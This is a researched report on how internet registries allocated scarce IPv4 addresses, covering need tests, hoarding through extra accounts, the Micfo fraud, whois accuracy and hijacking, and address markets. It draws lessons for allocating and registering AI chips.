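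Registries asked for unused legacy space back and got little of it. Stanford University returned a /8 in 2000, but when RIPE NCC contacted 400 legacy holders, only 16 gave up addresses. A need test that applied only to newcomers could slow the growth of inequality between them and legacy holders, but not undo it.

### Need or price?

Supporters of the need test saw it as fair stewardship. CircleID (2009) published a defence arguing that the registries' communities had deliberately kept addresses from acquiring a market value. Only organisations that were building part of the internet could get addresses, so nobody could profit by collecting them. A small provider with little money also had the same claim as a rich competitor with an identical network.

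Five months before the guidelines came out, Rekhter, Resnick and Bellovin (1996) proposed in a draft, *Financial Incentives for Route Aggregation and Efficient Address Utilization in the Internet*, that organisations should pay for addresses and be free to pass them on. They argued that a uniform rule for new providers ignores how fast each one is likely to grow, while a rule that takes business plans into account depends on subjective judgement. An organisation that had to pay would keep spare addresses only if they were worth the cost, and one that already had too many would have a reason to sell.

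Engineers discussed whether people could sell addresses without overloading the world's routers at a session of the Internet Engineering Task Force. Scott Bradner, who oversaw the session, is quoted in Skinner's *History of the Economics of the Internet?* (2026) describing how the organisers tossed tokens to the audience, who then tried to assemble them into sets. Bellovin wrote in *Market-based address allocation* that the proposal met so much resistance that its authors dropped it.

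Mueller revived the argument in 2008, about three years before the free pool ran out. He compared the need test to central planning. A registry judged each request from engineering plans, although the applicant always knew more about its own network. He also thought the test would become useless once the pool was empty. It could show that two applicants both needed a /16, but not which of them should get the only one available. A price would decide that without registry staff having to rank the applicants' businesses.

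There is some evidence that applicants found the system burdensome. At the end of July 2012 ARIN still had 52.6 million addresses available, yet organisations in its region had bought about five million from other holders since late 2009. The buyers may have wanted to avoid the paperwork, although ARIN nominally required them to show need too, or they may have wanted more addresses at once than ARIN would have given them.

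Critics also complained that the test favoured established networks and good forecasters. Fixing one of these problems makes the other worse. Checking present use stops applicants from winning large blocks with optimistic plans, but it holds back a young company that is about to grow. Considering needs further into the future helps that company but also rewards exaggeration. Anyone who allocated AI compute by need would face the same choice. Grants based on past use would give the most to established laboratories, while grants based on research plans would encourage applicants to write ambitious ones.

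Edelman, who advised ARIN's lawyers, suggested combining the two systems. An applicant would have to pass a registry's review and then pay a current holder for the addresses. The review would keep out speculators, who could not show need, and the payment would give holders a reason to sell unused addresses. He cited tradable pollution permits as support, which reportedly cut emissions at 55% lower cost than ordering every firm to make the same reduction.

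His combination would still exclude a provider that passed the review but could not afford the price. The Internet Governance Project's figures imply that buyers were paying about $10 an address by mid-2012, so a /20 would have cost roughly $41,000.

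## How did applicants hoard addresses and cheat the rules?

Registries charged little more than an annual fee for addresses that sold for $10 or more each on the open market. Anyone who could get a block from a registry could therefore profit by selling it, or by keeping it until the price rose. Those who tried this ranged from companies that openly used a loophole to a South Carolina businessman who invented applicants and went to prison.

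### The rush before the pools emptied

The simplest way to hoard was to ask for a large block just before the supply ran out. A registry saw applications rise, each with its own network plan, but could not tell which applicants meant to carry out their plans.

The rush in RIPE NCC's region came late and was fairly small. RIPE NCC staff wrote on CircleID that they had seen no major rush in the months before 14 September 2012, when the registry reached its last /8. In the final two weeks, though, they gave out as many addresses as they normally did in a month. RIPE NCC also received 417 membership requests in the third quarter of 2012, beating a record set during the dotcom bubble in 2000, according to CircleID's *New LIRs and Their IPv6 RIPEness* (2012). The need test probably kept the rush small, since a network with no new machines to list could not justify a bigger block.

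It is hard to say whether other regions had a larger rush. Yearly totals from APNIC Labs imply that networks worldwide received about 168 million addresses in 2011, 88 million in 2012 and 31 million in 2015, but a rush of a few weeks would not stand out in yearly figures.

### One block for every account

Once RIPE NCC reached its last /8, it stopped judging need and offered each account a single /22. Network operators had agreed on this rule in 2010 to keep some addresses for newcomers and stop a few big applicants from taking the whole reserve.

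Most members had one account, but RIPE NCC, alone among the five registries, let a member open several. It did this for companies that had merged or that ran separate divisions. For many years there were only 100 to 150 extra accounts, according to Schmidt, in *Multiple LIR Accounts*, a history by RIPE NCC's manager of registration services. (An LIR, or local internet registry, is the formal name for an account holder.)

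Cobley recalls in *RIPE NCC Members and Multiple LIR Accounts* that the person who wrote the 2010 policy and RIPE NCC's staff both pointed out that members might open extra accounts to collect more blocks, and that this would be difficult to control. On the day the ration began, Millnert (2012) explained the method to a network operators' mailing list in *RIPE in final /8 of IPv4*. A company could open a new account, receive its /22, transfer the block to its main account and close the new one.

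Few members did this at first. Account holders transferred 156 of the /22s between September 2012 and January 2015, about half of them in the last three months, according to *Alignment of Transfer Requirements for IPv4 Allocations* (2015) from RIPE, the open forum of network operators that makes RIPE NCC's address policies. By spring 2015 they were transferring about 24 blocks a month, or 10% of new allocations, within two years of issue.

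RIPE responded with a 24-month holding period, which took effect in July 2015. Opponents had warned, largely correctly, that it would not stop anyone from opening extra accounts and would only make speculation more expensive. Transfers fell at once, but the holding period did not apply to mergers, and members completed almost three times as many mergers in December 2015 as in the previous December. Speculators also had to keep each extra account open for two years, so the number of accounts grew.

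By 25 January 2016, 123 members, about 1% of the total, had used extra accounts to collect 609 of the 8,609 blocks (7%) that RIPE NCC had issued from the reserve. RIPE NCC could see this because the members had registered the accounts under their own names.

RIPE NCC's board stopped members from opening extra accounts in November 2015 and asked them what to do. It then recommended lifting the ban, and the members agreed in May 2016. The board feared that speculators would set up separate companies instead. RIPE NCC would then have known less about who really held the addresses, and each new company would have had a vote in its affairs. Doering (2024), a network engineer who took part in the policy debates, defended the decision, pointing out that a British company costs only a few pounds to set up. He thought speculators would have got the addresses anyway, and the records would have become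 less accurate.

RIPE NCC staff disagree about how strong this argument was. Gollan (2023), in *Who's Waiting on the IPv4 Waiting List?*, wrote that people did create extra companies during the ban. Schmidt is less sure. He says nobody could know how many organisations would have created them under a lasting ban, and that relatively few seem to have done so later. Checks on the owners of new companies have also become stricter since 2016, so a ban might work better now.

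Members had more than 5,500 extra accounts by late 2019, over a fifth of all accounts. If each extra account had collected its /22, members would have received about 5.6 million addresses through them, a third of the last /8. In 2015 RIPE NCC estimated that its pool would last another five and a half years at the then-current rate, but it lasted only four and a half.

Fees from the extra accounts also produced budget surpluses, which RIPE NCC usually returned to members as a discount on the next year's charges. Members who joined between 2016 and 2022 got used to fees that speculators were helping to pay, and later argued over what a normal fee should be.

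### RIPE NCC's queue for returned addresses

After November 2019 RIPE NCC had only returned addresses to give out. It offered a single /24 to accounts that had never received IPv4 addresses from it, and put applicants on a waiting list. Demand for extra accounts fell at first because a /24 was worth much less than a /22, but rising prices revived it in 2021. Schmidt (2021), in *IPv4 waiting list policy*, broke down the allocations and the queue by how many accounts each member had:

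| Accounts held by the member | Blocks issued over 24 months | Blocks issued, June to November 2021 | Requests waiting, December 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 24% | 25% |
| 2 to 9 | 18% | 22% | 27% |
| 10 or more | 34% | 54% | 48% |

One member had received 33 blocks. The queue harmed genuine newcomers more than it harmed speculators. A company planning to sell its block in two years could easily wait a few more months, but a new internet provider might not be able to start business without addresses.

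The waiting list still helped many newcomers. Gollan looked at 2,577 members that had only ever had one account on the list and had received their block by July 2023. Of these, 1,596 were using the block, had not passed it on and had obtained no other addresses by transfer. Only 97 had transferred the block away, and nearly all of those had then closed their membership. Gollan also gave the case for members with many accounts, arguing that some came from countries that were late to the internet, needed the addresses and paid the extra fees without breaking any rule, and that older members with plenty of addresses were in a poor position to criticise them.

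Extra accounts became unattractive again once IPv4 prices fell and RIPE NCC's fees rose. On 1 August 2026, 410 members had 708 extra accounts, and members had opened only 67 in the previous two years. Schmidt proposes that the community reconsider the practice while few members depend on it, because higher prices could bring speculators back.

### ARIN's waiting list

ARIN also kept a waiting list for returned and revoked addresses, but its applicants still had to show need. An organisation that received a block could not sell it for 12 months. After that, it could sell the block at the market price, having paid almost nothing for it.

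According to a proposal in ARIN's guide to its April 2019 policy meeting, staff noticed that many recipients sold their blocks soon after the 12-month wait. Most of the sales involved larger blocks, and many of the sellers already held a lot of addresses. Some rejoined the list after selling and repeated this. In several cases staff traced requests from supposedly separate start-ups to one IP address. Other start-ups avoided the 12-month wait by merging with another company, which could then sell the block.

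Staff could rarely prove fraud in a single case, because a company may honestly expect to grow and then fail to. They noticed the pattern only because there were so many similar cases. In January 2019 the board suspended the list, as ARIN (2019) announced the following month, and asked its elected policy council for a remedy.

Members proposed three remedies. One would have capped each grant at a /22, on the grounds that a small block was hardly worth cheating for. KrebsOnSecurity's *Tech CEO Pleads to Wire Fraud in IP Address Scheme* (2021) gives a price of $15 to $25 an address for the period, so a /18 was worth about $246,000 to $410,000 and a /22 about $15,000 to $26,000. Another would have doubled the holding period to 24 months. Its sponsors called this an incomplete solution that would not burden genuine users. The most radical would have abolished the list and auctioned returned addresses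 to organisations that passed the need test, so that ARIN received the resale profit instead of the applicant.

ARIN kept the list and adopted stricter limits, which ARIN's 2025 manual still contains:

- No organisation may receive more than a /22 at a time.
- An organisation that already holds more than a /20 may not apply.
- A recipient may not sell the block for 60 months.
- A recipient must wait 90 days before applying again.

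The new limits also removed some organisations that had qualified under the old ones. According to ARIN's *Discussion Guide* for a 2020 meeting, most of the people consulted thought this unfair, and the policy council recommended putting back those that held a /18 or less. According to the same guide, a company that buys a waiting-list recipient may take over its addresses at any time, but the holding period continues, so a buyer that merges six months into the period must wait another 54 months before it can sell.

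A small block with a five-year wait is a poor investment for a speculator. But ARIN also reserves addresses for networks moving to IPv6, and staff now find widespread abuse of that reserve. Some recipients rent out the addresses, use them outside ARIN's region or never run IPv6, according to *Safeguarding Registry Integrity* (Sweeting, 2025). Between January and May 2025, ARIN completed 23 investigations into this reserve and had 286 cases waiting for review.

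The abuse of the reserve also points to a weakness in holding periods. They prevent a sale but not a lease, so a speculator can collect rent until the period ends. The speculator also loses little by waiting if the price is rising. Holding periods would probably deter speculation more strongly in AI chips than in addresses, since chips usually lose value while their owner waits.

### Micfo and its invented companies

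In 1999, Amir Golestan founded Micfo, a web hosting company in Charleston, South Carolina. By 2013 Spamhaus, a group whose lists many networks use to block junk email, was blocking some of Micfo's addresses. Micfo then began supplying addresses mainly to virtual private network (VPN) services, which hide their customers' own addresses. Golestan told KrebsOnSecurity that Micfo had at one point brokered about 40% of the addresses used by the largest VPN providers.

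Micfo at first got its addresses from ARIN honestly, but later it no longer qualified for more. From February 2014, according to the Justice Department, Golestan created fictitious companies that he called "Channel Partners". Some were shelf companies, which are dormant firms already registered and offered for sale. He gave them websites and invented officers, and sent ARIN notarised statements in the names of people who did not exist. ARIN required applicants to count the addresses of every related company, but it could not tell from the paperwork that these companies were connected to Micfo.

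Sources differ on the size of the fraud. The Justice Department counted ten fictitious companies, while ARIN (2021) says it issued more than 730,000 addresses to 11 such companies. Prosecutors counted 757,760 addresses, worth $9.9 million to $14.4 million, or $13 to $19 each. The appeals court put the total for Micfo and the Channel Partners together at about 1.3 million. Golestan sold some of the addresses through brokers and made about $3.3 million. ARIN (2019) says his companies also received addresses from the waiting list.

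ARIN discovered the scheme in late 2018 because Golestan tried to sell too many addresses. Staff reviewing transfer requests from Micfo and one of the fictitious companies noticed a connection between them, which ARIN believes Golestan revealed by mistake. They blocked a sale worth about $6 million and asked the companies for documents.

Golestan's companies responded by suing ARIN just before Christmas and asking for an emergency order to stop it. The judge immediately ruled for ARIN. The companies also began the first arbitration under ARIN's contract in two decades, but Golestan refused the arbitrator's order to answer questions under oath. The parties settled on 1 May 2019. Five days later, the arbitrator found that the contracts were invalid and that the companies had broken them in any case (American Arbitration Association, *Interim Award of Arbitrator*, 2019). Nobody opposed ARIN's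 request for that finding, and the settlement included no admission of wrongdoing. Micfo paid $350,000 towards ARIN's legal fees.

ARIN recovered 532,000 addresses, about 70% of the prosecutors' total. It let buyers outside its region keep others that they had already bought without knowing of the fraud.

Federal prosecutors charged Golestan and Micfo with 20 counts of wire fraud that May, one for each payment the fictitious companies had made to ARIN. Golestan argued that addresses were not property, so nobody could obtain them by wire fraud. ARIN's contract has a similar clause, but the judge agreed with prosecutors that the right to use and assign addresses counted as property under the fraud law.

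The trial began on 15 November 2021. A notary who had worked for Micfo testified that Golestan had told her to certify false documents. On the second day he changed his plea to guilty on every count. He had previously told KrebsOnSecurity that he needed the companies to keep Spamhaus from interfering with his business.

In September 2023 the judge sentenced Golestan to five years in prison, followed by two years of supervision. He owed ARIN $76,978.25 in restitution, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Charleston County Man Sentenced to 5 Years in Federal Prison*, and had to give up the $3.3 million and some of the address rights. ARIN's *Micfo's Amir Golestan Sentenced to 5 Years in Federal Prison* (2023) reports that the judge hoped the sentence would deter others, remarking that "the Internet community is watching". An appeals court upheld the convictions in August 2025. Its opinion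 is reprinted in the Federal Public Defender's Office's *Appendix to Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2025), which Golestan's lawyer prepared for a petition to the US Supreme Court.

ARIN recovered most of the addresses through the case, but the fraud had run for almost five years before ARIN noticed. Although the notarised documents did not keep the invented companies out, each false document later served as evidence of intent.

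ARIN has since added checks when new organisations register. Staff now make video calls to applicants whose requests look suspicious and ask for government photo ID. In the first five months of 2025 they completed 62 of these reviews, of which applicants passed 58 and gave up or withdrew from the other four. An identity check can expose an invented officer, but it can't show how a real officer will use the addresses. Sweeting reports that about 30% of foreign customers who said they were expanding into ARIN's region were using its addresses elsewhere within 60 days.

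### The profit from one more applicant

RIPE NCC's members and Golestan acted on the same incentive. If a ration is worth *V* on the market and another applicant costs *C* to create and maintain, each extra applicant brings in a profit of *V* − *C*, so anyone who profits from creating one will usually profit from creating dozens.

*Start-up Blocks @ RIPE*, published by the address broker IPv4.Global, estimates that a /22 obtained through a new RIPE NCC account cost roughly $7,200, or about $7 an address. Two years after RIPE NCC allocated its last /22, the market price peaked at over $60 an address, making the block worth more than $61,000. A member with 30 such blocks could have made about $1.6 million before selling costs.

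Registries can reduce *V* with smaller blocks and longer holding periods, or increase *C* with fees and identity checks. They have to keep adjusting these measures because the market price can rise faster than their rules change. A need test does not remove the incentive, since an applicant who invents a company can also invent customers to show need.

A scheme that gave each company an equal share of AI computing time would create the same temptation to set up extra companies. The scheme's staff could limit each owner to one share only if they could find out who owned each company, and Golestan hid his ownership of companies from ARIN with little more than false names and a notary's stamp.

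## What did the public address directory show, and how accurate was it?

During Golestan's fraud, ARIN's public directory, whois, listed his invented companies just like real ones. Registry staff check the holder when they create an entry, but the holder is responsible for keeping it up to date. Many holders neglected their entries, and spammers gained control of some of the neglected address blocks.

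### What a record contains

Beverly, Phokeer and Gasser (2026), in *WHEREIS*, a study of whether registered locations match real ones, reproduce a typical ARIN record for a /24:

| Field | Entry | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| NetRange | 104.148.63.0 to 104.148.63.255 | The addresses in the block |
| NetName | WEB-OMEGA-DO-BRASIL | A label for the block |
| Parent | NET-104-148-0-0-1 | The larger block that contains this one |
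| OrgID | C05266659 | ARIN's code for the holder |
| OrgName | Web Omega do Brasil | The holder |
| Street and city | A street address in Goiânia, Brazil | The holder's postal address, not necessarily where it uses the addresses |

An organisation that deals directly with ARIN must also name administrative and technical contacts, a contact at its network operations centre and one for abuse reports. Each entry has a postal address, an email address and, optionally, a phone number. A contact can be a role, such as "network security team", instead of a person.

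An operator whose traffic disappears inside another network can look up that network's technical contact, and a company receiving spam can write to the abuse contact. A buyer can check that the seller of a block is its registered holder. Researchers use whois to study how organisations use addresses, and many security products use it to guess which country a visitor is in.

Police use the directory to find out where to send a court order. In APNIC's *The sub-allocation system undermines the integrity of whois accuracy* (2016), Grégory Mounier of Europol, the European Union's police agency, described a case in which intruders had stolen several million customers' details from a supermarket chain. The logs pointed to one IP address, and finding the internet provider's street address should have taken a couple of minutes. But the IP address was in a /24, a block of 256 addresses, that one provider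 had passed to a second. After several hours of searching, the investigators had linked the second provider to three people and five street addresses, in Britain, Serbia and Belize, and still did not know where to send the order.

Mounier blamed the chain of providers for the confusion. The first provider has a contract with a registry and is responsible for the accuracy of its customers' entries, but the registries' policies were vague about how it should make those customers supply correct details.

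### Why providers once reported their customers

While the free pools lasted, registries could make providers report by withholding new addresses. The 1996 guidelines by Hubbard and colleagues required a provider to tell the registry about each customer's block as soon as it assigned one. The provider could get no more addresses until it had submitted about 80% of this information. Since the registry aimed to give a growing provider only enough addresses for three months, the provider had to update its records several times a year.

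The registries also needed the reports to check whether a provider had used most of its last block. ARIN still requires providers to register every customer block of eight or more addresses within seven days.

The threat to withhold addresses lost most of its force when the registries had no more to give. In Europe, a task force reviewing the directory proposed in 2021 to stop requiring members to register every IPv4 assignment. According to RIPE's *Recommendation for APWG*, a core reason for the rule had been to show how much of their space members were using. RIPE's *Database Requirements Task Force Recommendations* explains that the task force still wanted holders to record any block they passed to another organisation. Mounier had warned of a similar problem with IPv6, because a network that receives a huge IPv6 block may never need another. The registries would then lose what he called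 their only "stick".

Organisations in ARIN's region still have some incentives to keep their records accurate. A company that wants to buy addresses must show how fully it uses those it already has, and a seller needs a current record before ARIN will approve a transfer. An organisation that plans neither to buy nor to sell has less reason to update its record. Nobile, an ARIN director, notes that failing to keep records accurate can lead ARIN to terminate the contract and revoke the addresses. But cutting off a working network over an old phone number would be a drastic penalty.

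### ARIN's yearly contact check

ARIN emails its registered contacts once a year to ask them to confirm their details, which takes one click. The email goes out on the anniversary of the last change to the contact's entry and again 30 days later, according to ARIN's *Show "Someone's Home" By Validating Your Point of Contact* (2017). If the contact has not replied after 60 days, ARIN marks the entry as invalid, and anyone who looks up the entry can see the mark.

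At first, contacts who ignored the message faced few consequences. Since July 2018, the date given by Sawyer (2019), contacts who don't respond have been able to do little in ARIN's online system except pay bills and correct their details. An organisation with no valid administrative or technical contact is locked out of everything else until one responds. ARIN also rejects a provider's request to pass a block to another organisation for redistribution if the recipient has no validated contact.

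Response rates were low before the penalty. Nobile's *POC Validation Stats* reported in 2011 that 14% of contacts were valid. By April 2018, 26% of 883,414 contacts were valid, according to Nobile's *POC Validation Statistics*. The rate was 53% for contacts at organisations that dealt directly with ARIN or its predecessors and 24% for those at customers of internet providers. These customers had often never dealt with ARIN, so an email asking them to click a link might well have looked like spam.

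These rates make the directory look worse than it was, since one working contact is enough to reach a network. Many contacts were also leftovers. In another count, Nobile classed 322,905 of 743,839 contacts as orphaned, ARIN's current term for entries with no addresses or active organisation attached. Counting networks with at least one valid contact better shows whether an outsider could reach somebody. The 2026 figures below come from ARIN's *Your Number Resource Record Is a Part of the Internet's Infrastructure* (2026).

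| Year | Legacy networks | Legacy networks with a valid contact | Others with a valid contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 30,726 | 52% | 87% of networks that ARIN issued |
| 2018 | 24,758 | 46% | 92% of networks that ARIN issued |
| 2026 | about 17,000 | 11% | 76% of organisations under an agreement |

The last row is hard to compare with the others because ARIN changed what it counted. Still, the records of networks that ARIN issued did not get worse between 2011 and 2018, although its free pool ran out in 2015. So these holders did not stop answering when ARIN could no longer reward them with new addresses. ARIN has not published a similar series for the customer blocks that providers were supposed to report, where the old incentive was strongest.

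The legacy group shrank by almost half, partly because holders sold their addresses. Nobile found that about 6,000 networks had left the group in one year, half through sales within the region and half through transfers to other registries. Organisations that sell or sign a contract have to update their records, so the remaining group increasingly consists of holders whose records nobody maintains. This may explain much of the fall to 11%. ARIN argues that legacy holders could check their details just as easily without a contract, which is true of those that still have staff who know about the addresses.

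A valid contact means only that somebody read an email and clicked, or updated the entry. It does not prove that the street address or the customer's name is right. ARIN says its wider accuracy programme also requires staff to have vetted the organisation within the past five years.

### Do registered locations match real ones?

Beverly and colleagues tested location by measuring how quickly machines replied. Light in a fibre-optic cable travels about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a reply that reaches Frankfurt 10 milliseconds after the query left there must have come from a machine within 1,000 kilometres. Nairobi is more than 6,000 kilometres away, so that machine cannot be in Kenya, even if whois lists it there. A slow reply is much weaker evidence of location, because congestion or an indirect route can also cause delay.

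The researchers obtained complete copies of the five registries' directories from 1 October 2024 and chose blocks containing a machine likely to respond. They sent test messages to each machine from 20 places, three in each registry's region and five in the country where the holder was registered. They compared the region where the machine could be with the registry's region and the region of the holder's postal address. In a test on 91 servers with published locations, the method placed twelve outside their registry's region, all correctly.

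Of 62,084 IPv4 blocks, 98.2% were found in the region that matched both their registry and their holder's address. Only 204, or 0.3%, were found in a region that matched neither. RIPE NCC's directory had the highest rate of full matches, at over 99.6%, and AFRINIC's had the lowest, at 92.2%.

The true number of misplaced blocks is higher, because the researchers counted a block as consistent unless they could rule that out. A commercial company repeated the test from more than 800 servers. Among the roughly 82,000 blocks that both had measured, the two together found 777 misplaced ones, or less than 1%. The researchers' network had caught only about a quarter of these.

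But the test was coarse. A block registered in Madrid and used in Moscow would pass, since RIPE NCC serves both cities. The test also could not show whether the holder's name was right, and it left out blocks where no machine answered, including the dormant ones most at risk of theft.

A mismatch does not necessarily break a rule. ARIN told the researchers that some of its misplaced blocks were used for hosting services, such as a data centre in Tokyo with a customer in Estonia, and that its policy allowed this. AFRINIC, which is stricter, reviewed 106 misplaced blocks from a fuller survey of its region. Its staff accepted 19 as legitimate, said 77 broke its policies, and called the other 10 unclear. Leasing accounted for some of the mismatches but not most.

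The researchers also tried to question address holders by writing to 16 network contacts listed in whois, but received no replies. Email addresses appear in 99% of ARIN's IPv4 entries, but in only 41% of RIPE NCC's and 29% of AFRINIC's.

Errors can spread from whois to the commercial databases that websites use to locate visitors. DB-IP identified only 7% to 38% of the misplaced blocks as outside their region, depending on the registry. IPinfo, which employs one of the researchers, identified 65% to 92%.

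Even a correct record can mislead someone investigating the past. *Back-to-the-Future Whois* (Streibelt, Lindorfer and colleagues, 2022) covered 14 million addresses that universities' websites and other services had used since 2015. It compared a lookup service that gives the network now using an address with a reconstruction of who used it at the time. The two disagreed on 0.49% of blocks for October 2022 but on 7.67% for 2015. Much of the error came from a /8 block held by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which later sold a large part of it to Amazon. About 75% of American universities seemed to be using Amazon's cloud in early 2015 according to the current data, but only about 60% according to the historical data. A police officer with an old log file could make the same mistake and send a court order to the new owner of a block.

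### How hijackers used neglected records

According to ARIN, hijackers search whois for address blocks that look abandoned. They impersonate the registered organisation to gain control of its account, or persuade an internet provider that they are entitled to use the addresses. Only registered contacts can change an organisation's entry, so a hijacker who becomes a contact can lock out the real holder. ARIN's public "invalid" mark warns honest users that nobody is answering, but ARIN admits that it is also "exactly the kind of signal hijackers look for".

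Employees of Adconion, an American marketing company, bypassed the registry and sent hosting companies forged letters authorising Adconion to use the blocks. The letters had fake letterheads and forged signatures. The employees sent them from email accounts they had created under the registered holders' own domain names, posing as the holders' staff. The hosting companies could look up the holder in whois, but this would only confirm that the name matched the one on the forged letter.

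Between December 2010 and September 2014, Adconion's staff took control of more than 500,000 addresses belonging to 11 organisations and sent over 10 billion marketing emails, according to the IRS's *Spammers plead guilty, company forfeits $4.9 million* (2022). They needed a steady supply because mail providers blocked each address once it became associated with spam. The scheme lasted almost four years, which suggests that few of the holders were watching their addresses.

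Adconion gave up $4.9 million. Five people pleaded guilty. The last three did so after their trial had begun, admitting misdemeanours in exchange for 100 hours of community service and a fine of up to $100,000 each. Golestan, who had cheated the registry itself, was sentenced to five years in prison for wire fraud, a much more serious offence.

ARIN says that identity theft and hijacking have since escalated. It set up a three-person team to investigate, and by the end of May 2025 the team had completed 12 full audits for the year and had 14 waiting, according to Sweeting. Strict identity checks also burden honest holders, who may have to prove that they succeeded a company that has changed its name, phone number and owners since the 1990s.

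### Privacy and access

ARIN's rules give households more privacy than companies. A provider that gives a home customer eight or more addresses may enter "Private Customer" and "Private Residence" instead of the customer's name and street, as long as the provider's own technical and abuse contacts are visible. A company may hide some of its contacts but must leave at least one public.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, in force since May 2018, protects information about people, not companies. Listing a company's name and address block raises few problems, but an engineer's name and phone number are personal data, which organisations may collect only as needed for a stated purpose. *Requirements for the RIPE Database* (Hilliard, Kennedy and colleagues, 2021) accordingly made keeping personal data to a minimum one of the directory's principles, alongside accuracy. These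 principles can conflict. A contact address for a role rather than a named person protects an employee's privacy and stays valid when staff change, but it does not tell police whom to question. RIPE acknowledges friction between network operators and newer users, such as police and regulators, because the two groups want different things from the same records.

Publishing contact details also attracts marketers. Tim (2023), a contributor to a network operators' mailing list, summarised a complaint that RIPE NCC did too little to stop people from harvesting contacts from its directory, although stopping them would encourage holders to enter real details.

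A newer system, the Registration Data Access Protocol (RDAP), lets registries show different users different amounts of detail. Whois returns plain text to anyone who asks, in a layout that varies between registries. RDAP returns labelled data over the web, and a registry can require users to identify themselves before it shows them more. Somebody still has to decide who qualifies and check that a person claiming to be a police officer is one. RIPE NCC already keeps some information about its members confidential and has a written procedure for police requests (*Handling Requests for Information, Orders and Investigations from Law Enforcement Authorities*, 2026).

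### Should the location of AI chips be public?

The case for a fully public list is weaker for chips than for addresses. A network operator may need to reach a stranger on another continent within minutes, because a fault in one network can cut off another. Chip owners rarely have such emergencies. Buyers, lenders, inspectors and researchers would be the main users of a chip record.

Publishing a registry of chips would also do more harm than publishing whois. The postal address in whois is often an office, and nobody can damage a block of internet addresses by going there. A public record of where chips are could show thieves which small sites hold equipment worth millions of dollars, and show a hostile state which buildings to sabotage or bomb first. Competitors could watch a company's entries grow and guess when it was preparing to train a larger model. The largest data centres are hard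 to hide, so their more sensitive details would be the number and model of the chips inside.

Outsiders could not check a confidential list, however. Beverly and colleagues could test five registries' records only because the registries gave them complete copies. They reported ten doubtful AFRINIC blocks to IPXO, a leasing company, which corrected the entries for two. If a regulator alone could see the chip records, errors could persist until the regulator found them.

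Tiered access could preserve some of these checks. A buyer could enter a chip's serial number and learn whether the seller was the recorded holder, without learning where the chip was. Approved researchers could study records with the exact sites removed. But the full list would then be a secret worth stealing, and a single break-in could expose every site on it. The address registries have not faced quite this risk with whois, because most of its data was public from the start.

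## What happened when registries allowed addresses to be sold?

Organisations traded addresses before any registry approved of it. From 2008 the registries allowed sales, partly because unrecognised trades would have made their records inaccurate. Organisations now buy tens of millions of addresses a year, at prices that have ranged from roughly $10 to $60 each.

### Trade before the registries allowed it

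The oldest accepted way to obtain another organisation's addresses was to buy the organisation. When one company took over another's network, the registry moved the addresses to the new owner because the same machines kept using them. Richter and colleagues note that such transfers long predate the market, and that most registries did not publish them because merger contracts are often confidential. A buyer that wanted only the addresses could therefore take over a dormant company that still held an old block, or buy a few routers along with the block, and report the deal as a merger. Nobody has a good count of how often this happened.

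Other traders told the registry nothing. The seller remained listed in whois as the holder, while the buyer asked its own provider to announce the block. Little prevents this, because a block works wherever other networks accept its routes, and the seller can also hand over control of reverse lookup. The buyer ran the risk that the seller, still the registered holder, would sell the block again.

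### Nortel's sale to Microsoft

The best-known early sale came from the bankruptcy of Nortel, a Canadian maker of telephone and network equipment that failed in January 2009. Its American business sold its assets, including legacy address blocks, under the supervision of a federal court in Delaware. Rickard's *Buying IPv4 Addresses* reports that Microsoft bought 666,624 of these addresses for $7.5 million, or $11.25 each. IPv4.Global's *Buying and selling IPv4 addresses* calls this the first sale of addresses alone with a public price.

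The court, whose task was to raise money for Nortel's creditors, approved the sale in April 2011 and treated Nortel's exclusive right to use the blocks as transferable. ARIN maintained that addresses were not property and that a new holder had to qualify under its policies. It had little legal hold over Nortel, which had never signed a contract for the blocks. But Microsoft presumably wanted a clean entry in ARIN's directory, and it agreed to sign a version of ARIN's contract for legacy holders. ARIN then accepted the sale as consistent with its rules.

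Mueller and others, in a study cited by Richter and colleagues, thought that ARIN had probably never assessed Microsoft's need and that ARIN's involvement was a "face-saving exercise". Like other early buyers in the region, Microsoft paid for addresses while ARIN still had free ones to give out.

### Why the registries changed their rules

RIPE NCC's region approved sales between members in December 2008, followed by ARIN's in 2009, APNIC's in 2010 and LACNIC's in 2016 (Livadariu, Elmokashfi and Dhamdhere, *On IPv4 transfer markets*, 2017). ARIN reported the first sale in October 2009.

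APNIC gives two motives for allowing sales. Holders would have a reason to part with spare addresses, and the registries would have a public record of where the addresses went. The second motive grew more urgent as the free pools emptied. If a registry refused to record a sale that happened anyway, whois would list the wrong holder, and the real user could not get a route certificate. Under the new policies, buyers had a good reason to report sales because they wanted the addresses registered in their own names.

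This gave the registries some leverage, which most of them used to impose conditions on buyers. But each condition gives the parties a reason to go back to trading in private. A chip registry that had to approve every resale would face the same problem.

### What ARIN asks of sellers and buyers

The seller must be the registered holder, have no dispute over the block, and send ARIN a notarised letter from one of its officers. According to ARIN's *Transferring IP Addresses & ASNs*, a seller cannot sell if it has received addresses from ARIN in the previous 12 months, and it cannot join the waiting list for 36 months after a sale. If the registered company no longer exists, its successor must first prove the merger, which ARIN's *Quick Guide To Internet Number Resource Transfers* says keeps the chain of holders clear. ARIN charges $500 to process the request.

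Buyers must meet the same 24-month rule as applicants for ARIN's own addresses. To buy a /16, which contains 65,536 addresses, a company must plan to use 32,768 of them within 24 months. A buyer that already holds addresses only has to show that it uses half of them, while applicants for ARIN's own addresses must show 80%. A company that uses 80% of its addresses can skip the forecast and buy as many as it already holds, up to a /16, once every six months.

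Every buyer signs ARIN's standard agreement, so each sale of a legacy block brings more of the old address space under contract. Mergers still have looser rules: ARIN does not test the new owner's need for the addresses and lets it keep their legacy status. It does ask for proof, such as a purchase agreement, that the new owner acquired the network that was using the addresses.

### RIPE NCC drops the test and APNIC keeps it

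RIPE NCC dropped its needs test in February 2014. According to BTW Media, which campaigns against needs tests, the successful proposal argued that the paperwork had made sense only while there was a pool of unallocated addresses to conserve. Refusing a buyer would not leave more addresses for the next applicant, since the seller could keep them. Supporters also expected more members to report their deals if there was less paperwork. Opponents worried that wealthy members would hoard addresses. The proposal answered that markets in other commodities worked well without such a test.

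After local operators voted to stop testing whether buyers needed the addresses, RIPE NCC's members could not buy from ARIN's region, which has the most legacy space. ARIN lets its holders sell abroad only to regions that also check need. Under a compromise reached in September 2015, a RIPE NCC buyer who brings in addresses from a region that requires the test must plan to use half of them within five years. ARIN's policy therefore still governs some purchases in Europe.

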